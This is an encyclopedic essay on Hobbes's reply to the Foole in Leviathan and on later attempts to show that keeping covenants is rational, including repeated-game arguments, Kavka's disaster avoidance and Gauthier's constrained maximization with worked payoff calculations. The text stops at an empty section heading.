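# Hobbes's Foole and whether breaking covenants can be rational

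## What the Foole argues and what Hobbes replies

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher whose *Leviathan* (1651) defends strong government by asking how people would live without any. In chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he interrupts his account of justice to answer an imagined opponent, the Foole (the spelling is his), who holds that breaking an agreement is reasonable whenever it benefits the person who breaks it. Hobbes calls this reasoning false. The exchange fills only a few paragraphs, but much of his political theory depends on it, because he derives government from an agreement. If people may reasonably break agreements for gain, subjects may reasonably rebel for gain. The problem arises even before an agreement is made, because, as Zenzinger observes in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, people will not enter contracts that they expect nobody to keep. Many later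 philosophers have found Hobbes's answer too weak and have tried to repair it, arguing either that people who break agreements end up worse off in the long run or that people are better off being the sort who keep them.

### Covenants in the state of nature

The state of nature is Hobbes's name for life without a common power that can enforce agreements. In chapter 13 of *Part I*, he describes it as a war of every man against every man. People are at war in this sense when they know one another to be ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even if they are not always fighting. Hobbes compares this to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. In the state of nature, each person has a right to anything he judges will help keep him alive.

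In chapter 14, Hobbes defines a law of nature as a general rule, found by reason, that forbids a person to do what destroys his life. The first law is to seek peace where there is hope of it. The second is to give up the right to everything, provided that others do so too. The third, which opens chapter 15, is to keep one's covenants. A covenant is an agreement in which at least one party trusts the other to do its part later. Someone who pays for bread and carries it home has made only a contract, but someone who pays today for next week's bread has also made a covenant. Hobbes defines injustice as "the not performance of covenant" and counts everything else as just.

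Hobbes holds that when neither party has yet performed and no power stands over them, any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void. He argues that words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger, so whoever performs first betrays himself to his enemy. But he also says that a prisoner of war must pay the ransom he promised in return for his life, even in the state of nature. In that case the captor has already done his part. This is hard to reconcile with a sentence in chapter 15 that says covenants become valid only once a civil power can compel people to keep them. The prisoner's case makes Hobbes's reply to the Foole easier to follow.

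### The Foole's case

The Foole argues that each person is responsible for his own preservation and contentment, so there can be no reason why he should not do whatever he thinks will serve them. He applies this to making and keeping covenants, and concludes that breaking one is not against reason when it benefits him. A little later he argues more generally that all voluntary actions aim at the agent's own benefit, and that the most reasonable actions are those that best achieve their ends.

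The Foole's opening line, that there is no such thing as justice, is stronger than the position he defends. He admits that covenants exist, that people sometimes break them, and that one may call the breach injustice. He asks only whether injustice can sometimes agree with the reason that directs every man to his own good. He leaves out the fear of God because he does not believe in God. Hobbes took the figure from the Psalms, where the fool says in his heart that there is no God. Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes’s Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, points out that the Latin edition of *Leviathan* keeps the Latin Bible's word for him, *insipiens*. She takes it to mean a man out of his mind, a darker figure than a simpleton.

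The Foole is hard to answer because his premises are very nearly Hobbes's own. Hobbes writes in chapter 14 that the object of every voluntary act is some good to the person who does it, and Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, remarks that the two men seem to agree about what reason is. Hobbes therefore has to show that breaking a covenant is against the interest of the person who breaks it, and cannot answer that one should keep one's word because it is right, whatever the consequences.

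The Foole picks examples where the prize is enormous and nobody is left to retaliate. Scripture says that men take the kingdom of heaven by violence (Springborg traces the allusion to Matthew 11:12), and the Foole asks whether taking it by unjust violence would be against reason if the taker could not possibly come to harm. The heathens who believed that Jupiter deposed his father Saturn still believed him to be the avenger of injustice. The English jurist Edward Coke wrote that if the heir to the crown has been condemned for treason, the crown still passes to him and the condemnation lapses at once. As king, he also rules the people who might have punished him. From these examples, Hobbes says, a man will readily infer that an heir who kills the reigning king, even his own father, does nothing against reason, whatever others call the deed.

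### The question Hobbes agrees to answer

Before replying, Hobbes sets aside mutual promises where neither side has any security, since those are not covenants. That leaves situations where one party has already performed or where there is a power to enforce performance. In both, he asks whether performing is against reason, by which he means against the *benefit* of the person whose performance is in doubt. He accepts the Foole's standard of reasonableness and disputes only what follows from it.

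Hobbes's stated answer is that performing a covenant "is not against reason". Taken literally, this is weaker than what he needs, because keeping a covenant and breaking it might both be reasonable. He then argues for the stronger claim, that breaking it is against reason. Kiesselbach thinks the case with an enforcing power needs little discussion, and that nearly all of the reply concerns the second performer in a state-of-nature covenant, the person whose turn comes after the other party has performed.

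Suppose two neighbours in the state of nature agree that one will guard the other's farm this week and the other will return the service next week. If both keep the agreement, each gains 1. If neither does anything, each gets 0. If only one keeps it, he loses 1 and the other gains 2.

| | Second party keeps | Second party breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **First party keeps** | 1 for each | first −1, second 2 |
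| **First party breaks** | first 2, second −1 | 0 for each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by breaking the covenant whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep it than if both break it. Zenzinger models the Foole's challenge as a prisoner's dilemma in which the parties move in turn. The reasoning starts with the last move. If the first neighbour has stood guard, the second gets 1 by returning the service and 2 by staying at home. If the first has not stood guard, the second gets −1 by keeping his word and 0 by breaking it. The second therefore stays at home in either case. The first neighbour can foresee this, so he expects −1 from standing guard and 0 from doing nothing. He never begins, and both end with 0 although each could have had 1.

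The Foole's advice is addressed to the second party after the first has acted, when breaking the covenant does bring more than keeping it. But if others know that a man reasons this way, few will act first with him. He gets his 2 only from a partner who has misjudged him, and nothing from anyone else. The game also explains why Hobbes wants the sovereign to threaten a punishment greater than the benefit men expect from the breach. Here breaking brings the second party 1 more than keeping, so a penalty of 1.5 would cut his reward from 2 to 0.5. He would then keep his word, and the first party could safely begin.

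### The reply

In the state of nature there is no sovereign to punish breaches of covenant, so Hobbes has to find the penalty elsewhere. He first argues that if an act tends to a man's own destruction, so far as anyone can foresee, an unexpected accident that turns it to his advantage does not make it reasonable. A gambler who stakes his house and wins has still gambled badly. This answers a Foole who merely points to villains who prospered, but it does not show that breaking covenants is unreasonable. Kiesselbach notes that Hobbes needs a further premise for that, namely that nobody can ever expect to gain by a breach.

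The rest of the reply is meant to supply it. In a state of war nobody can hope to protect himself by his own strength or wit. He needs confederates, and each member of a confederacy expects the same defence as the others. A man who declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him can count on no protection beyond his own power. Hobbes applies this to the covenant-breaker, who by breaking "consequently declareth that he thinks he may with reason do so". No society that unites for peace and defence will admit or keep such a man except by mistake. Hobbes says the man could not foresee that mistake and cannot reasonably rely on it for his security. If they cast him out he perishes, and if he survives among them he owes it to their ignorance of what is good for them.

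The second party does get his payoff of 2 in the game, but the breach may also lose him the allies who keep him alive. Zenzinger describes Hobbes's people as looking past the single exchange to its effect on their survival, an idea that later writers have developed with the theory of repeated games. But he also asks why, if people in the state of nature can see all this and so keep their covenants, they would be at war or need a sovereign.

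The more familiar difficulty lies in the step from breaking to declaring. A man's confederates learn something about him from a broken covenant only if they find out about it. If he breaks it secretly, they are acting sensibly on the evidence they have when they keep him, and he may even know them well enough to predict that they will. According to Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes’s Claim Against the “Fool”*, the reply fails to convince mainly because many covenant-breakers can reasonably expect that nobody will catch them.

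Hobbes answers the Foole's two grand examples separately. He dismisses the one about heaven as frivolous, since the only imaginable way to get there is by keeping covenants. To those who think that killing or deposing a sovereign earns a reward after death, he replies that nobody has natural knowledge of the next life, only a belief based on what other men say, so breaking faith on such grounds cannot be a precept of reason.

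Hobbes gives two arguments against rebellion. First, even a rebel who wins the crown could not reasonably have expected to, "but rather the contrary". Second, by winning it this way, he teaches others to take it from him in the same way. The second argument is better because it applies even to a successful rebel, and it contradicts the Foole's assumption that a throne puts its owner beyond other men's power. Still, both arguments are about likelihood. An heir who kills his father is next in line by law, and if Coke is right, the law will clear him as soon as he takes the throne. His odds are surely better than an ordinary rebel's, and Hobbes does not discuss them.

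### How much Hobbes meant to prove

Hobbes concludes that justice, the keeping of covenant, is a rule of reason and therefore a law of nature. His conclusion makes no exception for undetected breaches, but his argument seems to cover only detected ones. Scholars disagree about how to interpret this gap.

Hoekstra (1997), in *Hobbes and the Foole*, narrows the conclusion that Hobbes has to defend. He separates a Silent Foole, who keeps his opinion in his heart, from an Explicit Foole, who also says it aloud, and takes Hobbes to be answering the second. He adds a Flagrant Foole, whose open injustice amounts to a declaration. On this reading, the word "declareth" belongs in Hobbes's reply, because he is warning against announcing, in words or by conspicuous deeds, that one will break faith when it pays, and against relying on other people to overlook it. Hobbes's argument supports this warning,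 which is sound advice.

Peter Hayes objected in 1999 that "the only fool worth arguing against is the silent one", and Robson quotes him with approval. Hardly anyone needs persuading that it is unwise to advertise one's treachery. Robson adds that a successful argument against the secret breaker would also cover the open one, whose prospects can only be worse. This makes the secret breaker the more interesting opponent, but Hobbes may have been answering the open one. The text offers better evidence against Hoekstra. Springborg points out that in the opening the Foole speaks first in his heart and only "sometimes also with his tongue". The third law of nature is also a difficulty for Hoekstra, because it requires people to perform their covenants, and an argument that they should not be caught breaking them falls well short of that. Springborg thinks the Foole stands for the rebels and regicides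 of Hobbes's own day. That reading fits Jupiter, Coke and the murderous heir very well, but it explains less well why the central steps of the reply are about confederates in a state of war.

Kiesselbach believes that Hobbes saw the gap in his reply and could not close it. His chief evidence is the Latin *Leviathan* of 1668, in which Hobbes shortened the reply and dropped the words about the covenant-breaker declaring himself. Kiesselbach argues that those words drew attention to the reply's weakest assumption, that others will find the breaker out, and that Hobbes removed them without replacing them. Hobbes never asks what reason a man has to keep his covenant if he is safe from discovery. Kiesselbach also points to a passage soon after the reply, where Hobbes says that a just man's will is framed by justice and not by the apparent benefit of what he does, and praises the rare "gallantness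 of courage" that scorns to live by fraud. Hobbes would have had little need of this passage if he had been confident that justice is always in a man's interest.

Hoekstra had noticed the same omission and considered it a slight adjustment to an already modest thesis. The deletion is awkward for both of them, because it is unclear why Hobbes would cut the words about declaring if they expressed his point, or why he would print a version of the argument again if he had lost faith in it. Hobbes did not explain the change, and a wish to remove a misleading phrase would explain it about as well as private doubt would.

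Others think the reply is unfinished. According to *Reason and Justice* (2024), *Leviathan* is vague about where the Foole's folly lies because Hobbes never resolved a tension in his thought. Lovett (2019), in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, finds in the reply a claim, not fully worked out, that it can be prudent to prevent oneself from being fully prudent later. In a passage that Zenzinger quotes, the philosopher David Gauthier complains that Hobbes never makes the similar claim that keeping a covenant can be rational merely because it is advantageous to be disposed to keep it.

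## The argument that covenant-breakers lose in the long run

The most direct way to repair Hobbes's reply is to keep his standard, the benefit of the person who acts, and count the later effects of a breach more carefully. David Hume gave the central idea in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40): a man who makes a promise subjects himself to "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails. The American philosophers Gregory Kavka, in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), and Jean Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), developed fuller versions. At its strongest, the argument is that a covenant-breaker gains once but loses every later benefit that other people's trust would have brought him, including, in the state of nature, staying alive.

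### The game played many times

The two neighbours who guard each other's farms will need guards again next month. Suppose they play the game repeatedly, and that everyone in the district follows one policy: keep covenants with people who have a clean record, and refuse to perform for anyone else. A record is spoiled by what Kavka calls an offensive violation, which is a breach against someone who has kept the agreement or whom one expects to keep it. A defensive violation is a refusal to perform for a likely cheat, and it leaves the record clean.

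A neighbour who keeps his covenants now earns 1 in every round. One who breaks them earns 2 in the first round and 0 from then on, because nobody performs for him again. Keeping them therefore earns more in total if he expects more than 2 rounds, counting the present one. If the chance of a further round is always *c*, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − *c*), which exceeds 2 when *c* exceeds 1/2. Game theorists have proved many such results, known as folk theorems, which show that people who care only about their own payoffs can sustain cooperation if they are likely enough to meet again.

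All this assumes that everyone hears of the breach, and *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* rejects Hobbes's argument for that reason. To illustrate how much depends on this assumption, let *c* be 0.9. A neighbour in good standing can then expect 9 further rounds, worth 9 to him. By breaking now he gains 1 more than he would by keeping, but he puts the 9 at risk. If others find him out with probability *d*, he loses 9*d* on average, so he gains by breaking when *d* is below 1/9, or about 11%. If *c* is 0.99, the future rounds are worth 99 and the threshold falls to 1/99. A breach that brought him 11 instead of 2 would beat the 10 he could expect from a lifetime of honesty, even if everyone found out at once. The Foole's heir, who kills a king and takes his throne, is roughly in that position.

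Even if a habitual cheat is bound to be caught eventually, that alone would not make his policy imprudent. On the same figures, someone who breaks every covenant at a 5% risk of discovery each time has about a one in three chance of ending in disgrace, but he collects 13.8 on average, compared with 10 for an honest man.

### Rules for avoiding disaster

Kavka's defence of Hobbes starts from the fact that nobody in the state of nature knows the numbers in that calculation. Darwall (2008), in *Hobbes IV*, contrasts it with a simpler reading, on which Hobbes judges each act by the benefit the agent can reasonably expect from it. Hobbes would then have to hold that expected benefit never favours a breach, and the illustration shows that it easily can. On Kavka's reading, Hobbes is a rule egoist, who thinks each person should choose rules of conduct by how well they serve his own interests and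 then settle particular cases by those rules. As Darwall states it, the rule for covenants is to keep them except when doing so threatens one's life. Darwall compares breaking covenants to playing Russian roulette for prizes with a gun that has a great many chambers. Each pull of the trigger will very probably win something, but a sensible person still has a rule against playing.

The choice of rule depends on a principle of disaster avoidance, which says to pick the option that makes disaster least likely. Kavka had also used it to discuss nuclear deterrence, where a government must choose between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a larger risk of domination by its rival. He thought that neither of the usual principles suited such choices. Maximising expected benefit requires probabilities that nobody has, and maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignores how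 likely the outcomes are. To apply disaster avoidance, one need only judge which option is riskier.

Hobbes's people are in much the same position. A man may die whether he keeps his covenants or breaks them, so he cannot use maximin to decide, and he cannot tell whether his chance of being discovered is one in five or one in fifty. But he knows that he would probably die without confederates and that breaking covenants makes him more likely to lose them, which is enough for him to choose the rule of keeping his covenants.

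The principle is plausible where the stakes are as high as Hobbes makes them. It has less force in a settled society, where a tradesman caught cheating loses some customers and perhaps a lawsuit. A more selective rule is to keep covenants except when the prize is vast and discovery almost impossible. Kavka, returning to the Foole in 1995, called such cases platinum opportunities. He conceded that following this rule might bring more benefit than strict honesty, but he thought that people overestimate their chances too readily to apply it well, and that real platinum opportunities are too rare to be worth the risk. Anyone who adopts the rule also gives up the satisfaction of being genuinely moral. This is good advice for most people, but it does little to show that the Foole is wrong about rare cases like the ones he asked about, gaining a crown or the kingdom of heaven.

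Kavka considered another gap more serious. Members of a strong group may be able to cheat outsiders who are too weak to punish them, without losing the trust of their confederates, the only people whose help they need. The long-run argument gives them no reason to keep their covenants with these outsiders.

### If keeping covenants pays, why is there a war?

The better the argument works, the harder it becomes to explain Hobbes's state of nature, a difficulty Hampton pressed. If it is rational for the second performer to keep his covenant, the first can foresee that and safely perform first. The neighbours then guard each other's farms, other people strike similar bargains, and nobody needs a sovereign.

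Haji (1989), in *The "Inescapable" Prisoner's Dilemma*, examines two answers that Kavka gave. The first is that the first performer cannot count on the second to act rationally, because the second may give in to greed or short-term interest. The second is that defensive groups will more readily accept a man who failed to go first, presumably because he may only have been protecting himself, than one who cheated a partner who had already performed. Haji objects to the first answer that it would be arbitrary to suppose second performers more shortsighted than first performers. He finds the second circular. Covenants hold the defensive groups together, so the threat of exclusion presupposes that people in the state of nature keep covenants, which is what the threat was meant to explain. The repeated game partly answers this objection, since keeping faith and shunning breakers can support each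 other once both practices exist, but how they would begin among enemies remains unexplained.

Hampton attributes the war to shortsightedness, after rejecting two other explanations. Pride, revenge and love of glory could cause a general war if they were strong and widespread, but then self-preservation would hardly be people's ruling desire, as Hobbes says it is, and they could hardly cooperate to set up a sovereign. Rational competition for scarce goods could also cause a general war if each encounter were a single prisoner's dilemma, but then nobody could ever cooperate to end it. In her view, most encounters are rounds of a longer game in which cooperation is advantageous, but many people mistake them for single games. In *Critical Notice*, a review of Hampton's book, Zenzinger distinguishes people who cannot work out the long-term benefit from those who see it but care too little about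 the future. Farsighted people cannot tell whether their partners are shortsighted, so they refuse to cooperate too.

The same game can illustrate that this explanation also depends on how much a partner's treachery would hurt. With *c* at 0.9, someone who begins by keeping faith gains 10 from a farsighted partner and loses 1 to a shortsighted one. He should take the risk if the chance that his partner is farsighted is above 1/11, so shortsightedness would have to be nearly universal to stop him. But if treachery would take his farm or his life, a loss of 100, he needs a chance above 10/11, and a small minority of shortsighted people is enough to deter everyone. Hampton accordingly expects farsighted people to refuse high-risk ventures and many, but not all, of the safer ones.

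Ending the war raises a further problem. Hampton denies that people face a prisoner's dilemma when they choose a sovereign, because each would rather have any sovereign than none and they disagree only about who it should be. She thinks they could settle this through successive ballots, with supporters of weak candidates switching to stronger ones. Zenzinger replies that shortsighted voters would not think ahead, so the farsighted would have to set up the sovereign alone and force the others to submit. If the farsighted were numerous and recognised one another easily, they would already be cooperating and there would be no general war, while a small number of them would struggle to control everyone else.

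Haji objects to Hampton on different grounds, saying that she calls it rational to cooperate in the repeated game and then calls it rational for the same people to refuse. Hampton could answer that the right choice depends on what a person knows about his partner, and this may even help Hobbes. Someone who performs first gives some evidence of being farsighted, since he would not have gone first if he thought there would be only one exchange. The second performer therefore has better reason than the first to expect future exchanges worth protecting, and Hobbes needs this difference between them. Another paper, *Hobbes' Reply to the fool*, criticises both Kavka's and Hampton's arguments but still agrees with Hobbes that keeping covenants is rational.

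### Last rounds, other customs and false accusations

Kavka himself supplied the Foole with a rejoinder, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms refined in 1998. Suppose everyone knows that nobody will live to make more than a million covenants. In the millionth round, neither party has future covenants to put at risk, so both break their word. Everyone can foresee this, so keeping the previous covenant would bring no later benefit, and both parties break that one too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so nobody ever cooperates. The argument requires common knowledge, which is more than each person privately knowing the same thing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class may know that the teacher will be late while thinking that nobody else does. Once one of them says so openly, each knows that the others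 know, each knows that they know that, and so on.

Skyrms concluded that the Foole is right about a society in which everyone's rationality and self-interest remain common knowledge throughout, and that Hobbes may be right about one whose members are merely rational and self-interested. Even the first conclusion is open to doubt. Binmore argues in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge* that rational players would not necessarily keep reasoning backwards after someone had departed from the predicted course. If a neighbour stands guard in the first round, which no rational person would do according to backward induction, his partner must wonder what he will do next. The assumption of a known last round is also doubtful, since two people who had reached their millionth covenant would have good reason to question their belief that there could not be another. Hobbes can survive the backward-induction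 rejoinder, because actual people lack the knowledge it requires.

Another of Skyrms's objections is more serious. The folk theorems show that keeping covenants *can* be rational, but Hobbes wants to show that it must be. Keeping them is the best reply to neighbours who shun breakers. If the neighbours always break, it is best to break as well, and if they always keep, whatever anyone does to them, it is best to cheat them every time. Some stable arrangements even let some people regularly exploit others, who put up with it because they would do worse by resisting. Hobbes assumes that the Foole lives among people who reward good faith and punish bad.

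The economist Robert Sugden argued that such customs are likely to evolve, but in a more forgiving form than Hobbes describes. In a community where everyone occasionally makes mistakes, people who shunned every offender for ever would end up shunning everybody. Under the mildest of Sugden's rules, an offender regains his standing by keeping faith once with a partner who is entitled to break faith with him. This forgiveness weakens the deterrent. In the illustration with *c* at 0.9, an offender who is caught gets −1 instead of 1 in the next round, which has a 90% chance of taking place. His expected loss is 1.8, against a gain of 1 from the breach. A breach therefore benefits the offender on average if the chance of discovery is below 5/9, compared with 1/9 when neighbours never forgive.

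They must also catch the right person. In 1998 Gaylord and D'Andria built a computer model in which agents met at random and exchanged lists of known breakers, and the agents who shunned breakers did better than the breakers. But every agent in the model told the truth. When the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf let breakers add their innocent victims to the lists, the breakers did better, because honest agents who believed the lists punished the victims. Gossip is therefore a poor substitute for public records. Vanderschraaf gives the credit bureau as a better system. It lets a merchant trust a stranger's card, though it too depends on accurate reports. People in the state of nature have nothing like it, but they do live in small confederacies, where members may see for themselves who deserted whom. Hobbes's argument is stronger there than in a large society of strangers.

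### The breaker whom nobody can detect

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a Lydian shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges, who finds a ring that makes him invisible, kills the king and takes the kingdom. Glaucon thinks that anyone with such a ring would have no reason to be just. Hume gave the problem a more ordinary form in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" accepts that honesty is generally the best policy and usually follows it, but takes advantage of the exceptions. Browne, in *Morality and rationality*, treats the knave and the Foole as raising the same question.

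Vanderschraaf imagines an Invisible Foole who has the ring of Gyges. He can make a covenant while looking like someone else, take what the other party gives him and vanish. Plato has Socrates answer Glaucon that injustice corrupts the soul, but the Invisible Foole cares only for goods such as money and labour, so Vanderschraaf looks for a penalty in those goods. The ring might stop working, for example. If discovery is likely enough and people never forgive anyone they catch using the ring, he does better not to use it. But this only restores the risk of detection that the ring was supposed to remove.

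The Invisible Foole could also lose without being detected. Each victim knows that somebody cheated him, and may lose patience and stop keeping covenants with anyone. The people he then lets down may do the same, until nobody cooperates and the Invisible Foole has nobody left to cheat. Vanderschraaf proved that this threat can be enough to deter the Foole if everyone values the future enough. In practice, the strength of the deterrent depends on how likely one more breach is to cause this collapse. If future cooperation is worth 9 to the Foole and a breach gains him 1, he should hold back only if that breach has more than a one-in-nine chance of destroying cooperation. The risk might be that high in a confederacy of ten men, but it would not be in a city. Vanderschraaf grants that his replies are inconclusive, since the Invisible Foole has no guarantee that his neighbours would react in this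 way.

Robson's first argument for a psychological penalty is that guilt accumulates. The first few breaches are painful to someone with a clean conscience, and each later one hurts less but still adds to the guilt. A man who escapes it by growing numb will break more covenants, and so run a greater risk of exposure. Hume had similarly remarked that knaves mean to cheat in moderation until they meet a temptation they cannot resist. Robson admits that some people feel little guilt to begin with, and that practice may make others better at hiding. He replies that nobody knows in advance how he will react, which is a reason for caution, though a weaker one for a man who already knows he is callous.

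Robson's second argument is that a man who finds he can easily deceive his friends will realise that they can deceive him just as easily. The more he succeeds, the more evidence he has that others could be doing the same, and he may end up unable to trust anyone, even if he feels no guilt and is never caught. Robson directs this argument at people with long lives ahead. He allows that a man with three months to live, who can cheat undetected and spend the money on something that matters to him, seems to act reasonably. But even for someone with a long life ahead, success is weaker evidence than it looks, because a skilled liar has learned only that he himself can lie easily. If he believes that most people are honest from habit or conscience, he can go on trusting them while he cheats them.

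## Gauthier's argument that a disposition to keep agreements pays

The arguments from long-run loss use the Foole's own standard, the benefit of the particular act, so they fail wherever a breach really is safe and profitable. Gauthier (1986) changed the standard in *Morals by Agreement*. As his complaint about Hobbes suggests, he ties reason to the benefit of being *disposed* to keep covenants, not to the benefit of each performance. A disposition here is a settled tendency to choose in a certain way across many occasions. Gauthier thinks the Foole can escape refutation as long as he may ask about each performance separately.

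Gauthier also objects that Hobbes's remedy, a sovereign, is very burdensome to maintain, and that people who could keep their agreements without one would all be better off. Zenzinger replies on Hobbes's behalf that this matters only if people can do without a sovereign. Gauthier therefore needs to show that self-interested people have reason to become trustworthy. He had once thought this impossible, and wrote in 1967 that considerations of advantage could never justify accepting a real disadvantage. He retracted that claim in a 1983 lecture, *The Incompleat Egoist*.

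### Two ways of choosing

A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act that is best for him at the time, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximizer keeps fair, mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to do likewise. Otherwise she behaves just as he does, so she will not keep a covenant with someone she expects to cheat her.

According to Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993), a constrained maximizer compares what she can expect from keeping the agreement with what she would get if nobody kept it. If one of the two neighbours who guard each other's farms thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will keep his word, keeping hers brings 0.8 on average, breaking it brings 1.8, and universal breach brings 0. A constrained maximizer keeps her word because 0.8 is more than 0. A straightforward maximizer compares keeping with breaking, and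 breaks her word because 1.8 is more than 0.8. In this game, a constrained maximizer keeps her word whenever she thinks the other neighbour is more likely than not to keep his.

She also cares about the terms. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, explains that Gauthier came to narrow his definition because unscrupulous people can easily exploit someone who will cooperate for any gain, however small her share. A rational person will therefore keep only agreements that come close to being fair and to leaving no gains unused. The neighbours gain equally from their covenant, so fairness is not an issue for them.

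Gauthier insists that a constrained maximizer differs from a farsighted egoist, who gives up the profit of a breach now because he wants people to trust him later. The egoist has only worked out more carefully what will pay, whereas the constrained maximizer "reasons in a different way". Two constrained maximizers who recognise each other will therefore keep even the last covenant of their lives, which two farsighted egoists would both break. Because the last covenant is kept, the backward induction that Kavka and Skyrms discussed cannot start.

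Some game theorists, including Binmore, have thought that calling cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma rational is inconsistent with the logic of game theory. If assigning one act a payoff of 2 and another a payoff of 1 simply means that the person would choose the first, nobody could rationally choose the second. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, avoids this problem by using payoffs to represent what each person would prefer in decisions that involve nobody else's choices. This leaves open how a rational person should act on those preferences when others are choosing too, so Gauthier is entitled to give his own answer.

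### If everyone could read everyone else

Gauthier begins with people who are transparent, meaning that others can tell their dispositions with certainty. Among such people, it would still seem better to be a straightforward maximizer, who is disposed to break covenants, because breaking a covenant brings more than keeping it whatever the other party does.

Gauthier's answer is that the argument treats the other party's conduct as independent of one's own disposition, and it is not. A constrained maximizer keeps covenants only with people she takes to be like herself. Once she can see that her neighbour is a straightforward maximizer, she will not stand guard for him, and he never gets the chance to collect his 2. The payoffs to each disposition are therefore these:

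| | On meeting a constrained maximizer | On meeting a straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximizer** | 1 | 0 |
| **Straightforward maximizer** | 0 | 0 |

If one neighbour in ten is a constrained maximizer, another constrained maximizer gains 0.1 per meeting on average, while a straightforward maximizer gains nothing. Constrained maximizers do better as long as there is anyone to cooperate with, and no worse if there is not.

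In the lecture, Gauthier separates this from the weaker argument that egoists as a group do worse than they might. An individual egoist can reply to that argument that he is the victim of other people's choices and has made the best of his own. Gauthier grants that the egoist makes the most of his opportunities, but points out that his way of choosing affects which opportunities he gets. To show that this doesn't depend on reputation, Gauthier imagines someone who knows that she will face such a situation only once in her life. She still has reason to be a constrained maximizer if the other party can tell how she is disposed to choose.

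Gauthier's argument applies well to Hobbes's case of the party who performs second. Among transparent people, only someone who would really return the service gets the offer, and he ends with a payoff of 1. The Foole reasons correctly about what to do once the other party has performed, but among such people no one would perform first for him.

Mintoff points out that when the parties act at the same time, and each will cooperate only if they expect the other to, both may wait, and their dispositions do not settle whether they will begin. Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximizers would be circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested basing the definition on a readiness to reciprocate when moving second, which can be specified independently. Two people who see that readiness in each other can cooperate at once. Hobbes's covenants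 require the same readiness.

The argument also requires that people cannot change their dispositions at will. Zenzinger, following Campbell, describes someone who is a constrained maximizer while her partner is deciding and becomes a straightforward one once he has committed himself. If he knows she can do this, he learns nothing useful from reading her present disposition. Gauthier also compares only two dispositions. If some people kept their covenants with everybody, a third sort of person could cheat them while cooperating with constrained maximizers, and would earn 2 from dealing with them where a constrained maximizer earns 1.

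### If people can read one another only roughly

An earlier version of Gauthier's argument assumed that people are transparent, meaning that others can tell their dispositions with certainty. Nobody is, and after Derek Parfit pointed out the assumption, Gauthier replaced transparency with translucency. Others can tell a translucent person's disposition better than by guessing, but not with certainty. Koons (1994) identifies the central claim Gauthier needs, which is that a person is more likely to be taken for a constrained maximizer if she really is one.

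How much more likely depends on the payoffs and on who else is in the population. Adding 1 to each payoff in the neighbours' game and dividing by 3 simplifies the arithmetic without changing any of the comparisons. Cheating someone who keeps the agreement is then worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual breach 1/3, and being cheated 0. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, and *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for another constrained maximizer when they meet, and he exploits her.

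Everyone can count on 1/3, the value of mutual breach. A constrained maximizer gains another 1/3 whenever she meets someone like herself and they cooperate, which happens with probability *rp*. She loses 1/3 whenever a straightforward maximizer exploits her, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 whenever he exploits someone, which happens with probability *rq*. Their expected payoffs are:

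- constrained maximizer: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3
- straightforward maximizer: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

Constraint does better if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*, which means that *rp* must be greater than (1 + *r*)*q*. Dividing both sides by *rq* gives the condition

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

In a population split evenly between constrained and straightforward maximizers, constraint is the better disposition only if *p* is more than three times *q*. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, the ratio is 4, and constraint has the higher expected payoff, 0.433 against 0.400. If *p* falls to 0.6 and *q* rises to 0.3, the ratio is only 2, and constraint has the lower expected payoff, 0.383 against 0.433. People in the second case can still read one another better than by chance, but they are not translucent enough to make constraint the better disposition. A constrained maximizer there is only twice as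 likely to cooperate with another constrained maximizer as to be exploited by a straightforward one.

That degree depends on how many constrained maximizers there are. If nearly everyone is one, a ratio just above 2 is enough, because cooperation is frequent and exploiters are rare. If only one person in ten is, the ratio must exceed 11. Gauthier therefore claims only that constraint pays when a significant proportion of people are constrained maximizers who can identify one another reasonably well. He argues that such a population would be rationally stable, and compares this with the biologist Robert Trivers's claim that a population of reciprocal altruists would be genetically stable. This stability helps people who already trust one another, but in Hobbes's state of nature a few constrained maximizers would be living among many straightforward ones, and would have to tell the two apart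 almost perfectly.

The calculation leaves out the case in which two constrained maximizers meet but only one recognises the other, so that one keeps the covenant and the other, wrongly suspecting a cheat, breaks it. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) adds this accidental exploitation to the model, along with limits on the values of the measures of translucency, and thinks that these additions perfect Gauthier's argument within their scope.

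In the neighbours' game, accidental exploitation does little damage. Suppose that each person independently classifies a stranger correctly 80% of the time. Two constrained maximizers will both keep the covenant in 64% of their meetings, and in another 32% one will keep it and the other break it. The one who breaks it gains more than the other loses, so on average they each get 0.6 from a meeting. In the evenly mixed population, constrained maximizers again average 0.433 overall, against 0.400 for the others. Constraint pays only if people classify one another correctly more than 75% of the time when half of them are constrained maximizers, more than about 67% when nearly all are, and more than about 92% when one in ten is. The accidents would matter far more if a person who was let down lost their farm.

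### When everyone is choosing a disposition

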